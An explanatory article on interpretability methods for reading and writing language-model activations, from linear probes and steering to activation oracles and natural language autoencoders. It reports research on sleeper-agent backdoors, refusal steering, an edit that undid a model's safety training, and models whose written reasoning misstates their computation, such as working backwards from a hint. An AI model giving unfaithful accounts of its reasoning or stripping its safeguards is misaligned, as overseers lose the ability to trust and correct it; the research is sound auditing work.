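# Two-Way Communication Between People and the Internal Representations of Neural Networks

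## What two-way communication with a neural network's internals means

Two-way communication between people and the internal representations of neural networks is an area of AI research that aims to let each side read, question and change what the other represents. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers design the training procedure that sets those numbers, but they do not decide what the network learns, and the intermediate results it computes while running are long lists of unlabelled numbers. A representation is the way a network or a brain encodes information so that later processing can use it.

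Interpretability is the field that studies these representations, and most of its methods run one way, with a researcher examining a network. Some researchers want communication to run both ways. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat understanding and controlling AI as a single communication problem, in which people have to understand a machine's concepts and convey their own to it. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), which concerns systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic, uses "interfacing" for a similar idea, shared representations through which people and machines exchange information. Most of the work so far deals with language models.

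### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position.

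Transformer layers add to earlier results instead of replacing them. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write this as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) At any depth, then, the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

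Single numbers in these lists seldom have a clear meaning, because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Directions in the space of activations tend to have clearer meanings. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ, and the product φ · h (found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results) roughly measures how strongly the concept is present.

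Real models use thousands of numbers to represent each token, but this toy example uses three. The residual stream for "bank" in "They fished from the bank" starts at (1.0, 0.2, −0.5). Attention brings in information from "fished" by adding (0.5, 1.0, 0.0), and the MLP adds (0.0, 0.8, 0.5), which gives (1.5, 2.0, 0.0). If the direction for "river" is (0.6, 0.8, 0.0), the dot product with that direction rises from 0.76 before the layer to 2.5 after it, so the layer has shifted "bank" towards the side of a river. The "river" direction combines the first two numbers, so no single number represents "river".

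The hypothesis does not always hold. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which concepts lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting parts of the space, and they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a universal law. Both methods described next rely on it.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from an activation. In its linear form it computes

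ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W a set of weights, b an offset, and g a function that turns the raw score into a prediction. To build one, a researcher collects inputs and labels each of them, say as "about a river" or "not about a river". The researcher runs the model on all the inputs, stores the activations from one layer, and adjusts W and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself does not change. In the toy example, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0.0) and offset −1.5 gives "bank" a score of 1.0, which the standard logistic function converts into a probability of 0.73.

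Simple detectors of this kind can work surprisingly well. The survey describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers computed a direction from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous. These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%.

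A probe's high score shows that the information can be read from a layer, but not that the model uses it, since a layer can contain information that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's. If the difference is small, the first probe's accuracy may be due more to its own ability to fit labels than to what the model represents.

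### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. A common recipe takes the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the unwanted one:

v = mean(h | wanted) − mean(h | unwanted)

The researcher then replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as v. In the toy example, adding the river direction with α = −2 turns (1.5, 2.0, 0.0) into (0.3, 0.4, 0.0), and the probe's estimate drops from 0.73 to 0.27. Later layers would then work from an activation with a much smaller river component.

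The best-known real case is refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared activations on prompts that a model refuses with activations on prompts that it answers, and found a direction along which steering strongly raises or lowers the model's tendency to refuse. Steering also tests causes, which a probe alone cannot do. If pushing along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, the direction has some influence on it. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another, and that one push can disturb several features at once, so a successful intervention does not explain the mechanism behind the behaviour.

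### Why a probe plus a steering vector is still not a conversation

A person can read from a model with a probe and write to it with a steering vector, which some authors consider enough to call the communication two-way. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways people can work with a network's internals into inspecting, steering and editing, and calls a tool "bidirectional" when its user can both read and write. One of its examples, TalkTuner, shows users what a chatbot's activations encode about their demographic traits and lets them change that encoding. Such tools are rare outside research, and only three of the eleven interfaces the paper compares are meant for lay users.

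In all these cases, though, the person decides beforehand what to look for. If "bank" appears in a text as part of "blood bank", the river probe returns only a low number, which doesn't show that the researcher should have tested for blood instead. The probe may also have learned to detect outdoor leisure in general, which fits nearly all the labelled examples. It will then score well, and the researcher will keep calling it a river probe. These methods provide no way to clarify, in either direction, what was meant.

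Full two-way communication needs four operations. The person reads the model's representations and writes to them. The model forms a usable estimate of what the person knows, wants or has misunderstood, and it conveys its own concepts to the person, including those the person has no word for yet.

These operations also have to form a loop in which either side can notice and correct errors. Suppose a person asks what an activation represents and gets the answer "river", but when they remove the corresponding direction, the model continues writing about fishing as before. Either the answer is flawed or the model also represents the same information elsewhere, so the person asks again. When the person is the one who is mistaken, correction is more like teaching. If a follow-up question shows that they misunderstood a term, the model tries a different example.

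Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, centre their proposal on this loop. They contrast "inspective" interpretability, which examines a network's internals directly, with an "agentic" kind, in which the model helps a person to understand it over many turns of dialogue. Each side builds a mental model of the other. They argue that a system with no mental model of its user can only guess at what to explain, and so must rely on luck or long answers. But the approach depends on a cooperative model, and they concede that it may miss important behaviours of a deceptive one, so inspection may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also imagine combining the two, with researchers questioning a model while they alter its internals, as surgeons talk with awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have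 to keep its answers consistent with what the interventions reveal.

| | Linear probe | Steering | Ordinary chat | Full two-way channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads the model's activations | One property, chosen in advance | No | No, only its output text | Yes, with open questions |
| Person writes to the activations | No | Yes, along a chosen direction | Only indirectly, through the prompt | Yes |
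| Model reads the person | No | No | Only from what the person types | Yes, including misunderstandings |
| Model conveys its concepts | No | No | Only in existing words | Yes, including unfamiliar ones |
| Errors come to light | Only through separate tests | Only if the output looks wrong | In the text, with no check against activations | Yes, on both sides |

The last column describes a goal that current methods partly meet. Activation oracles, for example, are language models that answer free-form questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. According to Huang and colleagues, mainly expert auditors have used such tools so far.

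### Why ordinary chat does not suffice

The text a language model writes may not describe what happened inside it. Chat therefore doesn't guarantee communication with the model's internals, even though a person and a model can exchange questions and correct their own mistakes.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the model combined features that do addition with others that work like a lookup table, for cases such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup.

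That omission is harmless, but others are less so. In another case from the same work, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but the trace of its internals showed it working backwards from the hint and producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. Chen and colleagues measured how often models acknowledge such hints, and found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. Zaman and Srivastava have argued that tests of this type can overstate the problem. The trigonometry case does not depend on those rates, because the researchers compared the model's text with the computation itself.

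In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a larger scale. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. At many points in the written reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe on the activations, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and by having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of knowledge, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start, but the answer could be predicted from the text only much later, as the model kept writing as if it were still deciding.

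On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved together. The mismatch between the probe and the text-reader, measured by comparing how fast each gained accuracy, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions. Backtracking and sudden insight appeared in the text almost only in responses where the probe registered a large shift. Written reasoning is therefore evidence about a model's internals, but its quality is uneven, and a reader who has only the text cannot easily tell which passages are reliable.

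Ordinary linear probes, which look at one position at a time, did barely better than chance on this task. The probes that worked used attention to weigh many positions together. If the researchers had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the network's internal representations did not contain the answer.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

Even a perfectly honest chat with a network would use existing human words, which may not fit the network's concepts. An early attempt to match the two came from image recognition. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described the network's state as a point in one vector space and human concepts as vectors in another, so that interpreting a network means translating from the first space to the second. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), is now part of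 the field's history, but its basic approach is still used.

To ask whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a person gathers pictures of striped things (about 30 pictures were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to tell their activations apart at one layer. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector v. Up to here this is a linear probe. TCAV then takes each zebra picture x and computes

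S(x) = ∇z(a) · v

where a is the activation for that picture and z is the function that turns activations into the network's score for "zebra". S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which this is so: 80 out of 100 would give 0.8.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. The researchers therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. They found that in two widely used networks, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The vectors could also reveal associations in the pictures used to train them. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" vector, the three closest showed pinstripes.

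TCAV goes further than a plain probe because it tests whether the network's output is sensitive to the concept. Like a probe, it is still limited because a person has to supply the concept and the answer is one number.

Been Kim, the paper's first author, discussed what lies beyond that limit in a 2022 conference talk. In her abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, she set the goal of a language that would let people learn from AI and would be useful though imperfect, like all languages. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she pictured human and machine representations as two partly overlapping spaces, and the language is meant to enlarge the overlap. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) puts this picture in set notation, where H is roughly what humans know and M is roughly what a machine knows. M ∩ H is the knowledge they share,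 H − M is what only humans know, and M − H is what only machines know.

The standard example from M − H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. Nobody could have built a probe in advance for the pattern behind the move, because nobody could have labelled the examples. Schut and colleagues complain that most existing research covers only M ∩ H, and that interpretability researchers have tried, with limited success, to fit the rest of M into it. To understand something in M − H, a person has to learn something new, which is why Ayonrinde (2025), in the workshop paper *Position*, describes interpretability as partly teaching. For H − M, the task is the opposite, to get a human concept into the machine.

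Hewitt and colleagues expect that most concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out, on close inspection, to differ, and they call the search for human concepts in machines a "one way street". They propose coining new words for both sides to use. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation in an OpenAI model that tracked quite well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that the network has the human concept. They would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that no one has yet worked out. A probe would reveal those differences only if someone had thought to include them among the labelled examples.

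## Asking questions about a model's activations in plain language

A linear probe can test only for the property it was trained to detect. Newer tools replace the probe with a second language model, which receives an activation as part of its prompt and answers any question a person types about it. If the river probe returns a low score for the "bank" in "blood bank", a person can ask the second model what the activation represents instead. A reader is any method that turns an activation into text. Readers that take questions come closest to letting people converse about a network's internals, provided their answers accurately describe the activation.

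### How a query works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe the version that much later work builds on. The model under study is the target. The activation oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of extra weights, which the researchers train for answering questions about activations. A query has four steps:

1. The person runs the target on some text and records its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
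2. They write a prompt for the oracle, which gives the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's residual stream at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer.
4. The oracle's later layers work on the altered stream, and the oracle writes its answer as ordinary text.

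The addition follows the formula

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

where hᵢ is the oracle's own residual stream at placeholder i, vᵢ is the activation recorded from the target, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Take the toy activation for "bank", (1.5, 2.0, 0.0), which has length 2.5, and suppose the oracle's stream at the placeholder is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. The software stretches the "bank" vector to (3, 4, 0), so that it too has length 5, and the sum is (6, 4, 4). This rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations on the same text. It also throws away the original vector's length, so the oracle receives only a direction.

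### Readers that need no training

Earlier methods for reading activations used the model without modifying it. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published in 2020, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which normally converts the final residual stream into probabilities for the next token. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer, but only as a ranking of single tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method, the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is poised to put into words.

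SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, produce whole phrases. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that both methods copy a token's activation into a second prompt and let the model continue from there. The second prompt can be an unfinished sentence. To test whether the activation for a phrase about Italy carries information about money, a person can run the model on "The official currency of", followed by that activation, and check whether the model writes "euro".

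These methods often fail. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) attribute this to the fact that a model's early layers normally process embeddings, while activations from the middle layers are distributed differently. Researchers usually score Patchscopes generously, inserting the activation at each layer in turn and counting the answer as correct if it appears in any of the outputs. Even so, Patchscopes averaged only 38% when Li and colleagues tested it on six kinds of factual question with Llama 3.1 8B.

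### LatentQA, which can also write

Pan and colleagues overcome the mismatch by training the reader, which they call a decoder. Training requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody can label an activation by looking at it, so they choose the content themselves. They put an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", run the target on it and record the activations. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the effect of the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder starts as a copy of the target and learns to produce the answer from the activations and the question. The full set has 16,732 items: 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 pieces of information given in the prompt.

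A decoder could do well at this by picking up the word "pirate" from the activations at that word. For part of the data, the researchers therefore withhold those activations and give the decoder only the activations from the question about the sky, which still contain traces of the instruction because attention has carried it forward.

In the main test, the target played a famous person under a hidden instruction. The decoder received only activations from the user's side of the dialogue, while GPT-4 read the whole dialogue, including the target's replies. The decoder still identified more personas than GPT-4, by 2.7 percentage points on a mixed list and by 18.7 points on a list of scientists, who are harder to tell apart. In one case the target hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and only the decoder correctly identified Shannon. Accuracy on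 the scientists rose from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 92% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

The same decoder can write. Because it is a neural network, software can calculate how a small change to each number in the activation would alter the probability of any given answer. A person states the change they want as a question with its desired answer, for instance "What is the LLM's goal?" and "Promote veganism", and the software repeatedly adjusts the activation a:

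a ← a + η ∇ₐ log p(answer | a, question)

Here η sets the size of each step, and ∇ₐ gives the direction in which the answer's probability grows fastest. Ordinary steering needs examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, whereas this method needs only a sentence or two. In practice, Pan and colleagues pass the adjustment back into the target model's weights, so the edit is lasting.

On pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain a stereotype, the edit reduced the share of pairs in which the model found the stereotyped sentence more likely from 64.3% to 60.9%. The gain was small, but none of the other methods the researchers tried, including prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, gave a statistically significant improvement on both of their measures. Edits had a much larger effect when the researchers asked for a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist. The model then gave harmful answers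 to all 30 harmful requests and to 87% of 30 harmless ones, whereas it had given none before the edit. Anyone who can edit a model using plain language can apparently also undo its safety training that way.

### Activation oracles and hidden knowledge

Pan and colleagues trained on a narrow range of questions. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that could handle questions very unlike its training data, so they combined three kinds of material:

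- **System prompts.** The oracle answers questions about a model's hidden instructions, using Pan and colleagues' data.
- **Classification.** Seven existing datasets become yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
- **Neighbouring text.** The oracle receives activations from between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text will do.

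The mixture has about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target's layers. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end GPU.

The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned twenty copies of Google's Gemma 2 to play the game Taboo, each giving hints about one word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word did not appear in the prompts either. When asked directly for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a model followed an encoded instruction that it had learnt not to reveal. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions and the best earlier internal method 52%, but prompting the model to reveal the instruction worked better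 than either.

The oracles were trained only on the original models, never on the fine-tuned copies with the secrets, so this result is impressive generalisation. It is much less useful for auditing, because someone who does not know the secret word cannot tell which 21% of the answers are correct.

Karvonen and colleagues also used an oracle to compare models. They fine-tuned models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on an innocuous prompt. They gave the oracle the difference and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The answers helped an auditing program identify the subject of the bad advice about as well as a specialised tool did, without the roughly one hundred trial runs of tuning that the tool had needed.

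More varied training data helped in most cases. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. In another comparison, the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples but used neighbouring text for 60% of them. Most scores improved, even though the oracle saw fewer actual questions, and increasing the total to the full million improved them again. On the secret-keeping tests, though, oracles trained on the system-prompt data alone already matched the best earlier internal methods.

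The quality of the data may matter as much as the quantity. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that Pan and colleagues' questions encourage vague answers and guessing, because the questions often ask about details that the activations do not contain. The team had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that could not be answered from the text of the first part but might be answered from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their tests, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. They describe the gain in capability as marginal and the gain in ease of use as substantial.

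### Questioning an image generator

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) extends the method from language models to diffusion models, which make pictures by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. The researchers connected Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a Llama language model through a module that condenses the activations for the whole picture into 64 placeholders. They trained this oracle on about 2.5 million questions about finished pictures, which it had to answer using activations from partway through the process.

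At step 6 of 28 the picture is still blurred, and a vision-language model that looked at it did much worse than the oracle at describing the final image. The oracle also did well on questions about details the prompt didn't specify, such as what colour the letter would be for the prompt "capital letter a". When the researchers withheld the activations or swapped them between pictures, accuracy stayed low, so the oracle was not merely guessing from the question. It could read layout and lighting early on, and colours, textures and clothing later. A wrong answer at an early step could mean either that the detail doesn't exist yet or that the oracle failed to read it.

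The team then tested writing to the image model by adjusting it until the oracle gave the desired answer, such as "Pencil" when asked about the medium. Any method can succeed by changing the image beyond recognition, so they compared methods under a limit on how much the image could differ from the original.

| Method | Success, small change allowed | Success, larger change allowed |
|---|---|---|
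| Oracle reading activations | 41% | 81% |
| Concept Sliders (an existing steering method) | 17% | 76% |
| Vision-language model reading the blurred image | 16% | 31% |

The oracle's advantage was largest when the changes had to leave the picture nearly the same. An oracle that had learnt only accidental patterns should not have been able to guide such precise changes. However, the study covers only one image model, and another AI model judged the results.

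### What goes wrong in use

Real investigations are messier than tests with planted secrets. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found the original oracles of little use on a range of safety tasks. When they asked about a model's reasoning on maths and logic problems, about half of the answers were too vague to check, and others were specific but false. During one counting problem, the oracle brought up the letters in the word "banana", which were irrelevant. When asked to predict the result of a sum before the target model had written it, the oracle kept offering 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was −8369. This happens because, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, they never trained the oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles answer whether or not they have any basis for the answer.

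Some of these failures depend on the person's choices, including which layer to use. Karvonen and colleagues ran their tests at half depth. Bauer and colleagues found that performance on an 8-billion-parameter model peaked 62% of the way up, and that feeding in five neighbouring layers together worked better still. The best depth may differ between models and tasks. The oracles in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) avoid this choice by receiving activations from every layer of the target, each inserted at the corresponding layer of the oracle.

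Choosing which tokens to use is harder because it involves a trade-off. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change its mind, answers based on the last token's activation scored 1.26 out of 5, and answers based on the last 50 tokens scored 2.10. The information the oracle needed was spread over many positions. But every extra position gives the oracle more of the surrounding text to work from, which makes it less clear what a good answer proves. In the Taboo game, a single token sometimes even gave better results than the whole sequence.

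The wording of the question also affects the results. Oracles built on Alibaba's Qwen models tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activation. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50%, which is chance. When they instead compared the probability of "Yes" across cases, it separated sycophantic responses from others with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the poor results of Jakkli and colleagues were largely due to where the line between yes and no fell. That can't fully explain those results, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of score in their own sycophancy test and got only 0.60.

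The order of the options can matter too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked whether a model took itself to be in a test or in real use, once with "evaluation" first and once with "deployment" first, and averaged the results. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question for their secret-keeping tests and reported the one that did better on a separate set of prompts, which an auditor facing an unknown model does not have.

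Asking the same question repeatedly partly guards against invented answers. In the Taboo game, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per question and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but four fifths of the questions went unanswered. This method also can't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently, such as its bias toward 10 and 12.

A "no" from an oracle deserves particular caution because, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots, failing to report particular concepts that are present in the activation. An oracle also may not be worth the trouble when a person knows exactly which property they are looking for. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on several narrow tasks and could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, and a probe takes almost no compute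 to run.

### Recovering the text instead of reading the model

A correct answer can also mislead. Suppose the target reads a sentence about Italy and a reader, given the activation, answers that the country's currency is the euro. The target may have represented that fact, or the reader may have recovered the word "Italy" from the activation and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. In the second case, the person learns nothing about the target beyond its input text, which they already had. Researchers call this recovery of the input text "text inversion."

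Li and colleagues showed that this could explain much of the early success. They gave a model the original text and the question, but no activations. On the six kinds of factual question, Llama averaged 64%, the same as a decoder trained with Pan and colleagues' method, and Ministral averaged 68%, against the decoder's 61%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. For most of the six categories, the results were about as good as the decoder's. Questions that can be answered from the input text therefore don't test how well a decoder reads activations.

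They then built a test that should require knowledge from inside the target. They fine-tuned a target on biographies of fictional people and gave the reader activations from prompts that mentioned a person without stating the fact in question. When the biographies followed stereotypes, so that country and favourite food matched what the name suggested, the reader got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, it got 3%, and its answers fitted the old stereotypes better than what the target had learnt. With entirely invented facts, it got nothing right. When they taught the invented facts to the reader but not to the target, the reader gave "correct" answers in 12% to 45% of cases. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these would be lucky guesses, but hardly all.

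Karvonen and colleagues replied with oracles trained on their broader mixture. On their own version of the shuffled biographies, accuracy for three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These figures are low, but the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. The fine-tuned target models answered open questions about the biographies with over 80% accuracy but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not firmly encode those facts. The Taboo results are a better reply because the secret word never appears in the text, so an oracle can't recover it from there. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for NLAs, which named such words at 14% to 27% of positions.

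The most direct test keeps the text the same and changes only the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's reasoning on problems that were either complete or missing a key fact. The model's internal state should have differed between the two cases, but the oracle gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 fragments and never identified what was missing. But in another experiment, they steered a model so slightly towards talking like a pirate that its text hardly changed, and the oracle detected this before a language model reading the text did. An added vector is probably easier to detect than a missing fact. Bauer and colleagues included a same-words test in their benchmark and report a substantial improvement with their new training data.

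So readers can extract information that the text does not contain, but they do so unreliably, and a single answer does not show whether it came from the activations or was inferred from the text. Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model on the same task as their oracle. In one early run it performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't regard this as strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would add little to monitoring a model whose text is available, but it could still show whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information.

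An oracle might also infer something that the model itself has not, and none of these tests addresses this problem. In its account of the oracles, Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, gives the example of a model whose activations encode various details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. If the oracle drew that conclusion itself, its answer would be wrong about what the model had inferred, even though every clue came from the activations. A linear probe is less prone to this error because it is too simple to do much reasoning of its own.

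### Checking the answer against the target

One way around this problem is to accept that readers recover text and let people see that text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. One reconstructs the source text from the activation, and the other answers questions about that reconstruction without ever seeing the activation. A person can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from.

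Activation inversion goes further and uses the target itself as the judge. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a language model to take a direction v and write a passage x that makes the target produce activations pointing the same way. The score is

s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the target's activation at token t of the passage, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The writer starts as a copy of the target, practises on pairs of directions and real text, and then improves by reinforcement learning with this score as its reward. Its own knowledge can help it to think of a passage, but can't raise the score unless the target responds. Anyone with access to the target can check the result by running the passage through it.

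The generated passages need not repeat the source text. One test sentence, which never mentioned war, described a woman who kept a ration book in a drawer and whose letters stopped coming after a telegram. The model used the activation at the end of that sentence to write a new one about someone who did not come back from the war. On unseen text, a single generated passage reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, after a correction for what all activations have in common, compared with 0.60 for the best match from a search through 10 million tokens of real text.

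The method also works on directions that come from no particular text. It was given steering vectors for 334 known concepts and generated passages from them. A judge reading these passages picked the right concept out of ten 96% of the time, about the same as with NLAs (93%) and well above the text search (61%). The researchers also planted backdoors, which are small changes to the weights that make a model write about a subject such as rage after a trigger such as "Norway". When the method was given the direction that such a change adds to the residual stream, 85% of its passages contained one of the planted words. When it was given the direction that detects the trigger, 69% of its passages named the trigger if it was a topic, but none did if it was a three-digit code.

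Activation inversion gives people example passages instead of answers to their questions, so they have to work out for themselves what the examples have in common. A passage can match a direction closely and still suggest the wrong meaning. The examples also tend to resemble each other. When a language model used them to write descriptions of directions, the descriptions covered only 38% of the real passages that activate those directions, compared with 71% for descriptions written from real text. NLAs were better at naming ideas that a passage implies without stating.

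The researchers tried 512 directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The method failed for 6.5% of these directions, with none of 64 passages producing a response. It almost never failed for directions related to topics, but often did for those related to lists and tables. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone does not specify the context in which the target uses it, and they predict that NLAs and activation oracles will have trouble with the same directions.

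## Translating activations into text and edited text back into activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two halves, one that turns an activation into a passage of English and one that turns English text back into an activation. A person can edit the passage in between to change what it describes, whereas most tools for reading activations require a separate tool to make changes. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it into a more restricted form, which in an NLA is ordinary language.

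Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They applied it to three Claude models and released versions for several open models. Chalnev (2026) had independently arrived at nearly the same design, on a smaller scale, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. His name for it comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original.

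### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

The verbaliser is a full copy of the target model. The method multiplies an activation from one layer of the target by a fixed factor and inserts it into a fixed prompt in place of one token's embedding. The prompt contains an instruction to describe the vector in four or five short snippets, and the verbaliser writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The factor is large, so the inserted vector is much longer than a normal embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the extra length lets the vector pass through the early layers with little change, which would avoid the mismatch that hampers untrained methods such as Patchscopes.

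The reconstructor is a second copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside its own short prompt. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a vector) converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor receives neither the original activation nor the text that the target was processing, so the explanation is its only source of information about the specific case.

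### Training on the round trip

The main training of an NLA, unlike that of LatentQA, needs no correct descriptions of activations. It only compares the activation that went in with the one that came out:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and E stands for the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, receives only a direction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

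FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

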